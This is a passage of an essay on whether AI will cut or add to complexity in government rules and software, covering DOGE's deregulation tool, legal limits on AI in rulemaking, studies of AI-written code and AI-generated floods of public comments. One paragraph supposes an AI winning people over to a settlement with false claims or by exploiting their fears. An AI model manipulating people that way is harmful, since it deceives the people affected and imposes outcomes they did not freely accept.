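After the staff had responded, the software would draft the public notice, sort public comments by argument and draft the final rule. DOGE claimed that this would cut working time by 93 percent. In its slides, it estimated that lawyers would need ten hours to analyse and answer more than 100,000 comments without AI, and 12 minutes with it. Ten hours is about a third of a second per comment, which is too short to read one. A former Labor Department official told FedScoop, in *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD*, that such reviews often took weeks. If so, DOGE underestimated how much reading AI could save, but 12 minutes is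 also far too short for anyone to check the AI's summary.

A HUD employee told the Post that the tool had misread the law in a couple of places and wrongly concluded that regulations went beyond their statutes. DOGE's guide and slides don't include an error rate. If the tool were wrong about 1 percent of 100,000 deletions, agencies would remove 1,000 rules for a false reason, and opponents could challenge each removal in court.

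The presentation also said that the tool had produced "decisions on 1,083 regulatory sections" at HUD in under two weeks. The Daily Beast's *DOGE Goons Use AI to Delete Hundreds of Federal Regulations* reported these as deletions, but recording a decision in a spreadsheet does not repeal a regulation. The presentation said the tool had written all of the deregulations at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.

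The official count is much lower. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), which reviews regulations for the White House, lists 646 deregulatory actions for the fiscal year that ended in September 2025 in *Regulatory Reform under Executive Order 14192*. Only 218 changed the Code of Federal Regulations, the official collection of federal rules. HUD completed 14 actions and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau none. One action can remove many sections, so HUD's 14 could in principle cover all 1,083. But FedScoop's source, who knows the documents that DOGE gave HUD, could not tell from them or from official notices whether HUD had repealed any rule based on the tool's recommendations.

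Most of the 218 actions also removed rules that no longer had any effect, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Behind the $211.8 Billion* (2026). The Department of Agriculture took credit for deleting rules on tobacco programmes that Congress had ended more than 20 years earlier. The other 428 actions concerned guidance, policy letters and internal documents. AI should be very good at finding obsolete rules, and deleting them makes the regulations easier to read, but it saves little money if nobody was still complying with them.

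*Trump admin maps out sweeping rollback of regulations* (Revell, 2026) reports that the administration published a plan in July 2026 that targets 702 rules. OIRA released its figures for fiscal year 2025 in December, so the count for 2026 is probably still to come. As of late 2026, no federal repeal is confirmed to have resulted from the DOGE tool, though agencies may have used it without saying so.

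### Procedure and the courts

A US agency generally has to follow the same procedure to repeal a regulation as to issue one. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, it must publish its proposal, consider the public's comments and give its reasons. A court can strike down an arbitrary decision, so a poorly justified repeal may save no time. In the early 1980s, the Reagan administration dropped a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that officials had not properly explained why they rejected the option of requiring airbags alone, so they had to reconsider.

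Agencies already use AI for parts of this procedure. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) mentions a Treasury tool that identifies regulations to rescind and drafts the documents. Lee (2026) reports in *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* that the Department of Transportation and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention use AI to sort public comments. Using AI in rulemaking is legally risky, Lee explains, because agencies must show how they reached a decision, and people usually cannot trace how a current AI system reached its conclusion.

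Ascher and Lewis argue in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI* that an agency relying on a language model would have to explain how it chose the model, what instructions it gave and how it checked the results. An official who approved the output without thinking it through might also breach the duty to consider the evidence. They call their analysis provisional. Several weaknesses they list, such as invented facts and difficulty with long documents, should diminish in better models, but the duty of officials to consider and explain would remain until Congress or the courts changed it.

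AI could also make repeals more likely to survive a court challenge by reading every comment, picking out the objection most likely to succeed and helping the agency answer it before publishing the final rule. Drafting and reading would then take days, but the comment period would still last its usual 30 to 60 days because people need time to notice a proposal and respond. If everyone had an AI agent that watched for proposals and drafted a response overnight, Congress and the courts might accept a shorter period, but opponents of a repeal would have reason to resist the change.

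### Why unpopular rules last

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) how a small group can defeat a much larger one. Suppose a rule costs 100 million people $1 a year each and earns 100 firms $500,000 a year each. Repeal would save the public $100 million a year and cost the firms $50 million. The rule can survive anyway, because each firm will pay lobbyists to protect its $500,000 and hardly anyone will write a letter to save a dollar.

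AI could write a letter for a cent. But if the outcome is worth a dollar to the sender, and one letter has a one-in-a-million chance of changing it, the letter is worth only a ten-thousandth of a cent to them, far less than it costs. People also act from conviction, so cheaper organising would help the public somewhat, but it would also help firms' lobbyists.

Olson's later book *The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982) argues that such groups accumulate in stable countries and slow them down. An essay at Econlib suggests that AI could reverse this without the wars or collapses that removed the groups in the past. Its example is German tax law, whose complexity gives tax advisers work. If AI prepared tax returns for almost nothing, the advisers would have less money to lobby against simplification. The essay predicts that they would fight back, for instance by asking for a law requiring a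 certified professional's stamp on every AI-prepared return.

The argument is plausible for the advisers, but other people also benefit from complicated tax law. The taxpayers who claim each deduction would still want it if AI did the paperwork. Taxpayers who no longer notice the complexity would also have less reason to demand a simpler law.

Companies may also defend the rules they complain about. The GW Regulatory Studies Center cites the economist George Stigler, who observed that the cost of complying can keep new competitors out. AI that made compliance cheap would weaken this advantage for established companies, because a new firm could meet the same rules without a large legal department.

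The political scientist Steven Teles describes a different cause in *Kludgeocracy in America* (2013). A kludge is a clumsy patch that makes badly matched parts work together. Teles argues that American policy consists largely of kludges because a bill has to pass so many veto points, stages at which a person or body can lawfully stop or delay a decision. He compares these stages to toll booths because each gatekeeper can demand something in return for letting the bill through. AI could draft a simpler bill in minutes, but the bill would still have to get past the same gatekeepers and might end up as complicated as one drafted without AI.

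Jennifer Pahlka, a former deputy chief technology officer of the United States, gives more support to the view that AI will clear complexity away. In *Recoding America* (2023) she describes government technology as layer upon layer of policy and procedure. At California's unemployment agency, she met a claims processor who still called himself the new guy after 17 years. She also shows how advice becomes a requirement as it passes down a hierarchy, because officials who fear blame choose the strictest reading.

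Agencies can drop this kind of procedure without a political fight, because the law never required it. Officials need to know what the law does require, and they need some assurance that they won't be punished for relying on it. AI can provide the knowledge. Stanford RegLab, where Pahlka is a policy fellow, notes that she has cited STARA in making the case for AI in government. The assurance has to come from managers, auditors and legislators.

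### Cheaper legal work

Justin Curl, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue in *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* that lawsuits over rules and permits wouldn't necessarily become cheap and quick even if AI did legal research for cents. They point to rules that reserve legal work for licensed lawyers, the limited time of judges and other people in the process, and competition between the two sides of a case. If one side uses AI to file more motions and demand more documents, the other has to respond.

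Such competition could use up all the savings from cheaper legal work, as it does in the economist Gordon Tullock's model of contests. Two sides compete for a sum *V* by putting in efforts *x* and *y*, and each unit of effort costs *c*. Each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort, so the first side's expected gain is *Vx*/(*x* + *y*) − *cx*. This is largest when *Vy*/(*x* + *y*)² = *c*. If both sides are alike, *x* = *y* and the equation becomes *cx* = *V*/4, so each side spends a quarter of the sum at stake, whatever a unit of effort costs. In this model, if AI made legal work ten times cheaper, both sides would buy ten times as much and spend the same amount as before.

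Real courts are less wasteful than this, because the facts matter and judges can limit the length of filings. The best reply to Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan, however, is that much legal work has no opponent. A will, a lease or a benefits application should get cheaper wherever the law lets people use AI for it, and some places are relaxing their rules. Arizona, for example, has let nonlawyers own law firms since 2021. Many people also now go to court without a lawyer. In Tullock's model, a person who goes from making no effort to matching the other side's raises her chance of winning from zero to one half, which is a large benefit even if total legal costs rise.

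Competition between opposing sides matters more for repeals and permits, because someone usually objects. If a developer uses AI to prepare a stronger application, the neighbours can use it to prepare a stronger appeal. The court case may then be better argued on both sides but take just as long.

### Interstate 95

On 11 June 2023 a tanker truck caught fire under Interstate 95 in Philadelphia, and part of the motorway collapsed. Officials expected repairs to take months, but traffic was moving again on 23 June, without any help from AI.

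Governor Josh Shapiro had declared a disaster emergency, which suspended the state's normal bidding and contract procedures. The state hired a contractor already working nearby, without asking for competing bids. Federal rules already exempt emergency repairs like this from a full environmental review. Union crews worked day and night, filling the gap with a lightweight material made from recycled glass and laying temporary lanes on top.

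The state gave up the chance of a lower price, other firms could not compete, and the public had less opportunity to object. The repair was also temporary, and crews needed many more months to build the new bridge.

The case shows that officials can skip much of the usual delay when they want to. But hardly anyone opposed this project. The road was going back where it had been, on land the state already controlled, and the federal government had promised to help pay. A new motorway through the same neighbourhood would have taken people's homes, and the residents would have used every available procedure to stop it.

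Skipping the same safeguards can also be expensive. In 2020 the British government bought protective equipment for health workers without normal competition, and gave priority to suppliers that politicians and officials had recommended. It later wrote off £8.7 billion of the roughly £12 billion it had spent in the first year. Much of the loss came from falling prices, but some of the equipment was defective or unsuitable. Waiving competitive bidding for a single bridge is much less risky than waiving it for a year.

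AI could change this trade-off by checking a contractor's prices and record in minutes, so governments could buy quickly without skipping the checks. It would also make the remaining delays more noticeable, because designing the bridge would take hardly any time. Either change could lead governments to waive more rules without waiting for a disaster.

### Bargains, compensation and persuasion

A superintelligence would quickly find and interpret rules, and it would predict their effects far better than people do. It would still face disputes over complex rules that benefit somebody, and it could look for a deal in those cases.

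The rule in the example costs the public $100 million a year and earns the firms $50 million, so both sides would be better off if the rule were repealed and the firms were paid an amount between those figures each year. Congress did something similar in 2004, when it abolished the quotas that limited who could grow tobacco and how much. Growers and quota owners received about $10 billion over ten years, funded by a levy on tobacco companies. The leftover tobacco rules that the Department of Agriculture was deleting in 2025 presumably included some from the quota programme.

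Such deals are rarer than one would expect from the arithmetic, partly because the firms know best what the rule is worth to them. They can claim $90 million and hold out for it. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that if a buyer and a seller keep their valuations private, and neither can be sure that a deal would benefit both, then without outside money no voluntary procedure can guarantee that every worthwhile deal is made. The theorem also applies to a superintelligent mediator, unless it can work out the valuations itself, which it might do from prices and company accounts if it had access to them.

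A deal also has to last, but the next legislature may stop the payments or bring back the rule, so the firms will want more money up front. And if governments regularly buy out harmful privileges, people will lobby for new ones to sell. A superintelligence could design contracts that reduce both problems, but it could not by itself stop a future legislature from changing the law.

Where the dispute isn't about money, AI might help people agree on what to do. In an experiment that Google DeepMind researchers published in *Science* in 2024, small groups of people in Britain gave their opinions on divisive political questions, and an AI wrote statements meant to win the whole group's support. Participants preferred these to statements by human mediators 56 percent of the time. That is a modest advantage for an early system, but participants only had to endorse a text, and their jobs and homes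 weren't at stake.

People have agreed to a settlement if they understand it and could have refused it without being punished. It is imposed on them if they would have lost their livelihood by refusing, or if an AI won them over with false claims or by exploiting their fears. An imposed settlement can remove a rule as fast as an agreed one, and the official record may look the same. The difference matters to the people who lost, and to everyone else because many of these rules are checks on power.

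Optimists believe most political conflict comes from mistrust, bad forecasts and promises that nobody can enforce. If neighbours oppose new housing because they expect more traffic, a more accurate forecast and a guaranteed payment if it proves wrong might satisfy them. Advanced AI may also make societies much richer, and if national income doubles, the same compensation takes half as large a share of it.

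The opposing view is that the remaining conflicts would be about values and power. *To What Extent Is Intelligence the Bottleneck?*, a personal blog post, argues that incentives, power and a lack of coordination perpetuate many large problems that people already know how to solve. It suggests that a large bureaucracy would use a superintelligent planner to make "better slide decks" for what it had already decided. The post offers examples but no measurements, and it underestimates how much intelligence could improve coordination. Finding a bargain that suits thousands of people is partly an intellectual problem, and an AI could be very good at it.

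The objection is much stronger for values and power. Someone who thinks it is wrong for the tax agency to give its records to immigration officers will probably not change her mind for a payment. Growth doesn't help an official who wants to keep control of a permit, because the total amount of control stays the same and any decision he gives up goes to somebody else. A superintelligence might therefore buy out most tobacco quotas and tax deductions, but disputes over privacy or over who decides would end only if one side changed its mind or lost.

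## Whether AI adds complexity faster than it removes it

An organisation becomes simpler only if it removes old code and rules faster than it adds new ones. AI makes both easier. An agent can delete a thousand unused lines of code and write five thousand new ones the same day. A model that helps a city find pointless reports can also help a resident draft a twenty-page objection to a block of flats. Most theories of how software and institutions age predict that complexity will be added faster than it is removed.

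### Theories of growth and decay

In *Laws of Software Evolution Revisited*, the computer scientist Meir Lehman sets out eight laws for programs that do a job in the real world, based on work that grew out of a study of IBM's programming begun in 1968. The first law is that people must keep adapting such a program or it becomes steadily less useful to them, partly because introducing it changes the work around it. The second is that each adaptation adds complexity unless somebody works to reduce it. The sixth is that users keep needing more functions.

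Programmers who spend a week tidying code cannot spend it adding new functions, but if they never tidy, each new function takes longer to add. Lehman concludes that either way, a system's growth slows as it ages, because resources are always limited. An organisation with many cheap AI agents might be able to both tidy its code and add functions.

The evidence for Lehman's laws is thin. Lehman had studied about five systems, with at most about twenty data points, and he admits that intuition influenced his choice of the word "law". Critics objected that he was describing how people behaved at one company in the 1970s. If they are right, AI agents would be a new test of the laws.

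In *Why Does Software Rot?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson proposes more broadly that as systems adapt to their circumstances, they become more fragile and harder to adapt again. He distinguishes a system's content, which people can change without touching the rest, from its architecture, which they can't. The more content people fit to an architecture, the harder the architecture is to change. In Scalable Path's *Why Software Eventually Rots and How to Beat the Clock*, he says that large systems slowly get harder to change usefully "and we throw them away". In another post on his blog, he suspects that law and regulation are decaying in the same way.

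In *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988), the anthropologist Joseph Tainter argues that societies solve problems by adding officials, rules and specialists. The first layers bring large gains in output and tax revenue, but each further layer brings less, and eventually the society is paying a great deal for very little and may collapse. *The collapse of complex software* (Lawson, 2022) applies this argument to programming.

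AI changes the cost of complexity in Tainter's account. Suppose, for illustration, that *C* units of complexity bring a society a benefit of 20√*C* and cost *k* each to maintain. The net benefit, 20√*C* − *kC*, is largest when *C* = 100/*k*². If *k* is 1, the best amount is 100 units. If AI halves *k*, the best amount rises to 400 units, and total maintenance costs double from 100 to 200. Net benefit also doubles, from 100 to 200, so the society is better off. Cheaper maintenance can therefore justify more complexity, although the society would be in trouble if the cheap maintenance stopped.

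### Would an AI itself decay?

Hanson doubts that AI would escape decay. He points out that machine-learning systems trained in one domain are usually harder to train in very different ones. He also thinks people who imagine a superintelligence improving itself forever haven't thought enough about decay.

In *Would an artificial intelligence “grow old”?* (2015), the computer scientist Daniel Lemire disputed the idea that updates damage software, using Linux as his main example. Linus Torvalds wrote its core to run on one kind of personal computer. By 2015 it had over 20 million lines of code from more than 14,000 programmers, and it ran on phones and much of the internet. If updates damaged software, Linux should have deteriorated faster than programs that hardly anyone changes, but Lemire thinks it became more robust and flexible.

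Lemire attributes this largely to modularity. If a phone's sound fails, the fault is probably in the sound driver, a few thousand lines of code that programmers can replace without touching the rest. An AI that could renew itself part by part the same way would never have to grow old, and he expects older AIs to be better than younger ones at most things.

Hanson replied that systems like Linux last because their architecture suits a stable problem, so nobody has had to change it. A commenter on Lemire's post described a system in worse shape, the software in Nortel's telephone switches. Almost everything in it depended on everything else, and programmers added features by copying a colleague's code and changing the parts they understood. The commenter still thought really smart software would solve this problem.

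Current AI models show some decay when developers keep training them. In a 2024 *Nature* study, Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and colleagues trained neural networks on long sequences of tasks. In one series of image-recognition tasks, accuracy fell from 89 percent on an early task to 77 percent on the 2,000th, about the accuracy of a much simpler model. The networks kept their ability to learn when the researchers continually reset a few little-used units. This resetting resembles the renewal Lemire had in mind.

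Developers of large models mostly avoid the problem by training a successor, often from scratch, and retiring the old model within a few years. This fits Hanson's prediction that people throw old systems away, but it is much easier than replacing a tax agency's database, because the successor can learn from the same data and has no live accounts to take over. Customers, however, have written instructions, checks and workarounds to suit the old model, and have to test them all again with the new one.

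### What happens to AI-written code

Records from one company are fairly reassuring about short-term quality. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed set of changes to a program, and merging it means accepting it.

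The company reached its target after ten months. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The study's main estimate is that using AI raised a developer's output about 1.5-fold. Two stricter methods found average gains of only about 14 and 18 percent. Those gains could be due to chance, but the methods may also understate a gain that grows with use. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes than before. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, they were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature.

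Two weeks is too short to show whether code is hard to maintain, and people were also checking less of it. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share that got a written comment from a person fell from about 39 to 21 percent. The share with an automated review rose from about 19 to 84 percent.

The company's codebase grew from about 4 million to 6.5 million lines between 2024 and 2026. Maintenance work, which includes tests, documentation and cleanup, grew in line with total output, so developers did not use their extra speed mainly for cleanup. Using AI raised output by 44 percent in newer repositories (collections of code) but by only about 12 percent in those created before 2022, and the 12 percent increase could be chance. Lehman's fourth law predicts roughly this pattern, since it holds that the rate of useful work on a system stays about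 constant throughout its life, whatever managers do. But the newer repositories also use more modern technology, which may explain the difference instead.

*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) comes closest to measuring directly whether AI adds more complexity than it removes. Liu, Widyasari and colleagues ran automatic checkers on public code before and after each of 302,579 changes that carried the label of an AI tool. The changes introduced 432,748 "code smells" (features that make code harder to maintain, such as unused variables) but removed 439,817. They introduced about 1.5 security problems for each one they fixed, which implies a net increase of about 7,600, slightly more than the net fall in code smells. They also introduced more errors that can make a program fail than they fixed.

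About 23 percent of the problems AI introduced were still there in the latest version. There is no comparable figure for problems introduced by people, and about one in seven of the problems the researchers checked by hand was a false alarm.

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by some of the company study's researchers, found much worse results. It compared 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, an AI coding tool, with 1,380 similar projects that did not. The Cursor projects added code several times faster in the first month, but that gain disappeared after two months. Code complexity rose by 42 percent and warnings from automatic checkers by 30 percent, and both stayed high. The share of duplicated lines rose by 7 percent, which may be due to chance.

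Much of the extra complexity came from having more code. After adjusting for codebase size, the study attributes an increase of about 9 percent to Cursor. It also estimates that complexity would have had to triple to cancel the gain in speed, so the gain probably faded because many developers stopped using the tool. Most of these projects adopted Cursor between August 2024 and March 2025, when coding agents were far weaker than they are now.

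Newer agents still make their own code worse as they extend it. In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 36 problems that grow in stages. One problem starts with a tool for searching Python files, and later stages add other languages. An agent that hard-codes Python throughout the first version has to rewrite much of it later.

The benchmark measures erosion, which is the share of a program's complexity found in functions with more than ten independent paths through them. It calculates each function's complexity by multiplying the number of paths by the square root of the function's length in lines. Erosion rose in 77 percent of the runs. On average, the agents' code was twice as eroded as that of 473 human-written projects, and it got worse faster. Telling the agents to write clean code made their code better at the start but did not slow its decline.

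It looks like better models could fix this decline. The strongest model tested, GPT 5.5, produced some of the least eroded code, and stronger models have come out since. Also, the agents' only instruction was to solve the problem, and they began each stage with no memory of their earlier reasoning. A company could instead have its agents spend every fifth session tidying the code.

Untidy code matters most if it slows down the next person who works on it. In *Echoes of AI*, Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI-assisted code has this effect, using 151 participants, nearly all professional developers. Some added a feature to a web application with or without AI, and others then extended that code without AI. The second group took about as long to extend code written with AI as code written without it, and the quality of their work was similar. The experiment took place in late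 2024, before coding agents were common, and covered only one handover.

Another way to judge AI-written code is to see how soon somebody changes it. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, analysed the same 854,139 lines in 88 ways. Code from agents that people supervise, mostly GitHub Copilot, tended to last longer than human code. For Devin, a more autonomous agent, whether the code outlasted human code depended on the method. In every analysis, people made most of the later changes to agents' code. Long survival doesn't prove that code is good, because people may keep code they are afraid to change. The IRS's Master File, for example, has lasted longer than almost any other software.

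| Study | What it measured | How long it followed the code |
|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues, on one company | Output, reviews, undone changes and bug fixes | 28 months for output, but only 7 or 14 days for bug fixes after a change |
| Liu and colleagues | Problems that AI changes introduced and fixed | Under 3 months for about half of the changes, over 9 months for the oldest |
| He and colleagues, on Cursor | Speed, complexity, warnings and duplication | Up to 6 months after adoption |
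| Orlanski and colleagues | Erosion and wordiness as agents extend their own code | 3 to 8 stages |
| Borg and colleagues | Time and quality when someone else extends the code | One later task |
| Rahman and colleagues | Time until somebody changes a line | At least 5 months |

Legacy systems take decades to become a serious problem, so these studies can't show how AI-written code will age. They suggest that agents can clean up code about as fast as they clutter it, but that organisations have so far mostly used them to write more code.

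### Floods of paperwork

A software team can reject a bad change, but courts, planning offices and regulators often have to accept what people send them, and sometimes have to answer it. AI has made it much easier to write to them.

In 2019 Max Weiss, a student at Harvard, used a language model to write 1,001 comments for a public consultation on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme, and submitted them through the government's website. They made up more than half of the 1,810 comments received, and people who tried to tell them from human comments did no better than chance. Cruder software had already flooded a bigger consultation, on federal internet rules in 2017, where New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments were fake. A language model can make each fake comment different, so looking for duplicates no longer catches them.

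Weixin Liang and colleagues estimated in 2025 that AI had helped write about 18 percent of the text in complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau by late 2024. The bureau received about 1.7 million complaints in 2023 and about 3.2 million in 2024. That rise can't be attributed to AI, because most of the complaints concerned credit reports, and some companies file such complaints in bulk for their clients. Many people who used AI would presumably have complained anyway.

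The evidence from courts is mostly about mistakes. By the end of 2025, the legal researcher Damien Charlotin had collected more than 500 decisions, from several countries, in which courts dealt with invented citations or other false material from AI. The collection shows that people use AI in court both with and without lawyers, but it leaves out filings with no detected error and doesn't show whether the total number of filings has risen. For people who want to object to a planning application, a British service called Objector offered in 2025 to prepare the objection for £45, far less than a consultant would charge, but we can't tell from the price how many more people object.

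Cheaper writing can lead to new rules in four steps.

1. People send more applications, appeals and complaints, because each one takes less effort.
2. The office cannot keep up, so it introduces limits, fees, identity checks or declarations about the use of AI, and buys software to sort what arrives.
3. The new requirements make it harder to write to the office without help, so more people use AI.
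4. People learn what the sorting software favours and adjust their text, and the office changes the software and the rules again.

AI use has already led some US institutions to add rules. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, found that AI might be helping some scientists submit large numbers of grant applications, including one who submitted more than 40 in a single round. Since September 2025, it has limited each lead scientist to six applications a year. The rule is simple and affects few people, but universities now have to count applications, and NIH has to enforce the limit. Some US judges also require lawyers to disclose or certify how they used AI, and the requirements differ between courtrooms.

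AI can also reduce the work of reading. If it triples the number of letters but lets officials deal with each in a third of the time, their workload stays the same. Agencies that sort public comments with AI can answer a repeated argument once. A superintelligence could easily read everything, but the office would still have to decide each application that the law entitles someone to make, and people would still have reason to apply. Some of the extra applications will come from people who were always entitled to a benefit but never managed the forms, and paying them is necessary complexity even though it adds work.

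### When cheap rewriting helps

Those who expect AI to clear complexity away can answer that code decay matters less as rewriting becomes cheaper. *The Evolution of the Laws of Software Evolution* (2013) gives a 1974 version of Lehman's first law, in which a system keeps changing until it is more economical to replace it. AI brings that point forward. If a rewrite costs $5 million and saves $500,000 a year in maintenance, it pays for itself in ten years. If AI cuts the cost to $200,000, the rewrite pays for itself in less than five months, and an organisation could let its code get messy and replace it every year.

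Speed helps too. Hanson thinks full replacements often fail because the old system keeps changing while the new one is being built. A rewrite that takes 11 days, as Bun's did, leaves the old system little time to change.

The argument works when one owner controls the whole program and has good tests, as Bun's team did. The tests record much of what the program must do, so it matters less that nobody remembers why the code looks as it does. The cost of a rewrite also includes checking it, which for a payments system may be far more expensive than writing the code.

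It fails when many owners depend on a shared interface, the agreed way for separate programs to exchange data or requests. Another commenter under Lemire's post pointed out that programmers could change an interface in early Linux whenever they liked. Later they had to consider hundreds of device drivers, installed copies that nobody could upgrade, and thousands of programmers who expected the old behaviour. Lemire replied that keeping old interfaces is a choice, and that Apple changes its own. Apple can do this because other companies will pay to keep up with its changes, but a county court has no such power over the law firms, police forces and prisons that exchange records with it.

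Suppose that 200 organisations use an interface and each has a 99 percent chance of updating its software within a year, independently of the others. The chance that all of them update is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 percent. In most cases, then, somebody will have to keep the old interface running beside the new one, which adds complexity. If AI wrote and tested the update for every organisation and raised each one's chance to 99.9 percent, the chance that all of them finish would be about 82 percent. AI could therefore help a good deal, except where the software's owner refuses the update or no longer exists.

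### The balance

Complexity falls only if people remove it faster than they add it. Suppose an organisation has an amount of complexity *C*, and each year it adds an amount *a* and removes a share *r* of what it already has. The yearly change is then *a* − *rC*. If *a* and *r* stay the same, *C* eventually settles at *a*/*r*.

The table applies this to an invented organisation that starts with 10 million lines of code.

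| Case | Added per year | Share removed per year | Change at the starting rate | Eventual size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 2 million | 10% | +1 million | 20 million |
| AI doubles writing | 4 million | 10% | +3 million | 40 million |
| AI doubles writing and removal | 4 million | 20% | +2 million | 20 million |
| AI doubles writing, removal rises fivefold | 4 million | 50% | −1 million | 8 million |

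If AI speeds up writing and removing code equally, the codebase reaches the same eventual size, but sooner. For the codebase to shrink, AI has to speed up removal much more than writing. That is possible in principle, because agents are good at finding unused code, but someone has to ask them to remove it. Customers pay for new features and seldom notice when a company deletes something. Cheaper code also raises demand for code, as Hanson argues in *Software Rot & the Economics of Code*.

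Lines of code are a crude measure of complexity, since a useful feature and a forgotten subroutine count the same. A better measure is the time and money it takes to make a typical change safely. If both keep falling in systems more than ten years old while those systems grow, the extra complexity is doing little harm. If they rise even though agents are improving, AI is adding to the problem. The company that He and colleagues studied could publish these figures for its oldest code, along with the faults that appear a year or more after a change.

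If AI is removing complexity faster than it adds it, agents should be spending a growing share of their work on maintenance and deletion, and organisations should be switching old systems off instead of connecting new ones to them. Governments should be repealing more requirements than they add, and their offices should be deciding cases faster without adding limits on who may write to them.

The data on human review are harder to interpret. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations that work on AI. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80 percent of the changes that showed no trace of AI. The rate for changes with traces of AI was typically about 8 percentage points lower, though the gap disappears when each contributor counts equally. For contributors the study calls "fleet operators", apparently people who run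 many agents at once, the rate fell below 30 percent. A low rate could mean that automated checks have become good enough to replace human reviewers. But if nobody can explain the code when it fails, the organisation has created a new legacy system, possibly within months.

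## Building new systems instead of repairing old ones

A legacy system doesn't need to be repaired if its users can move to something else. An advanced AI could build a better service alongside the old program, without having to recover its lost requirements or get past the people and offices that can block changes to it. As users moved over, the old system would lose its purpose and its budget, and eventually someone would switch it off.

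New systems have bypassed old ones without AI. In 2007, when most Kenyans had no bank account, the telephone company Safaricom launched M-Pesa, which let people hand cash to a shopkeeper and send money by text message. Kenya got a national payment system without waiting for banks to open thousands of branches. But Safaricom kept its customers' money in ordinary banks, and it could start only because the central bank let it operate without a banking licence. Anyone who argues that AI could bypass old systems has to account for this kind of dependence on old institutions, whether the newcomer builds an interface, a company or a whole industry.

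### A new interface on an old system

The cheapest way to avoid repairing an old system is to leave it running and add a new interface. The US Department of Commerce does this for some of its data (ExecutiveGov, 2026). Matt Passos, its acting chief technology officer, said that the department does not always have the money or expertise to modernize old systems, and that changing one affects every system connected to it. Commerce therefore links its existing data sources to an AI service through application programming interfaces (APIs), which let programs exchange data. Staff at the Census Bureau and the weather and ocean agency NOAA, for example, can query the data through an AI model without moving it.

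The General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, launched the AI service, USAi, in August 2025. GSA's *AI in Action* (2025) calls it the government's first shared platform for experimenting with AI models. More than 20 agencies now use it.

The Census Bureau has also added a layer for the public. FedScoop's *Federal officials tap open-source standard to improve GenAI access to public data* describes a new server that passes questions from outside chatbots to the bureau's existing API, which retrieves the data. Luke Keller, the bureau's chief innovation officer, calls the open-source standard behind the server "one of many answers".

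Wrapping works well for reading data, because a badly worded query doesn't change any records. Writing data is harder, because a change of address sent through the wrapper still has to pass the old program's checks and reach every other system that keeps a copy. If the old program updates its records only at night, an AI using the wrapper, however capable, will see yesterday's balance all day. By Hyrum's law, each new user of the wrapper also comes to depend on the old system's behaviour, which makes the system harder to replace later.

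Customs and Border Protection is converting old components into modern versions instead of wrapping them. According to ExecutiveGov, it uses AI coding tools to do this about 40 percent faster than it had projected, with technical staff reviewing the output. It had expected some components to take five to seven years. If 40 percent faster means 40 percent less time, they would take three to four. Commerce's case for wrapping will weaken if such savings become common, although it would still be short of funds.

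The Department of Commerce's *DOC Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (2025) warns that legacy purchasing processes can delay access to AI, and calls modernizing the department's infrastructure essential. USAi lets agencies try models before buying any, and GSA has also set out to drop the rule requiring AI cloud providers to have a sponsoring agency before they enter the government's security approval process.

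### What factories gained from electric motors

American factory owners first used electric motors to drive their existing equipment. In a steam-driven factory, one engine turned long shafts under the ceiling, and belts carried the motion down to the machines. The shafts turned all day even if few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop the whole factory. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) dates the first factory motor to about 1883. Early adopters replaced the steam engine with a motor but kept the shafts and belts. A few older plants still worked this way in the 1960s.

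In 1899, according to the economic historian Paul David (1990), electric motors made up less than 5 percent of the capacity for driving factory machinery, and only 3 percent of American homes had electric light. Both took about two decades to reach half. In *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, David and Wright (1999) put the motors' share at just over 50 percent in 1919 and nearly 80 percent in 1929.

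Productivity also rose late. For about three decades, manufacturing output relative to labour and capital had grown by less than 1 percent a year. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew by more than 5 percent a year, and productivity growth rose in 13 of the 14 main industry groups. By then firms were giving each machine its own electric motor, which removed the need for overhead shafts. They could then put up light single-storey buildings, arrange machines in the order of the work, and change one department without stopping the others.

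Owners had waited because their old plants still worked. Suppose an old plant costs $10 million a year to run, and a new one would cost $8 million plus $3 million a year in loan repayments. The owner keeps the old plant because the new one would cost $1 million more a year. If AI cut the repayments to $1 million, the new plant would cost $9 million a year, and the owner would build it. Cheaper rewriting likewise makes it worth replacing software sooner.

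This history supports building new systems over wrapping old ones, but it is a poor guide to how long AI will take. Faster, Please!'s *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* is one of several pieces that compare it with today's AI. An AI can propose a new layout on the day it is installed, which an electric motor could not do. AI can also spread through existing computers and networks, whereas electricity needed power stations and wires. Both differences suggest that AI's gains will come sooner than electricity's did.

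Ownership, however, makes a public system harder to replace than a factory. A manufacturer could tear down his own building while his customers went on buying the same cloth. Nobody owns a court system or a tax system in that way, and redesigning one requires changes from many people who have no duty to cooperate.

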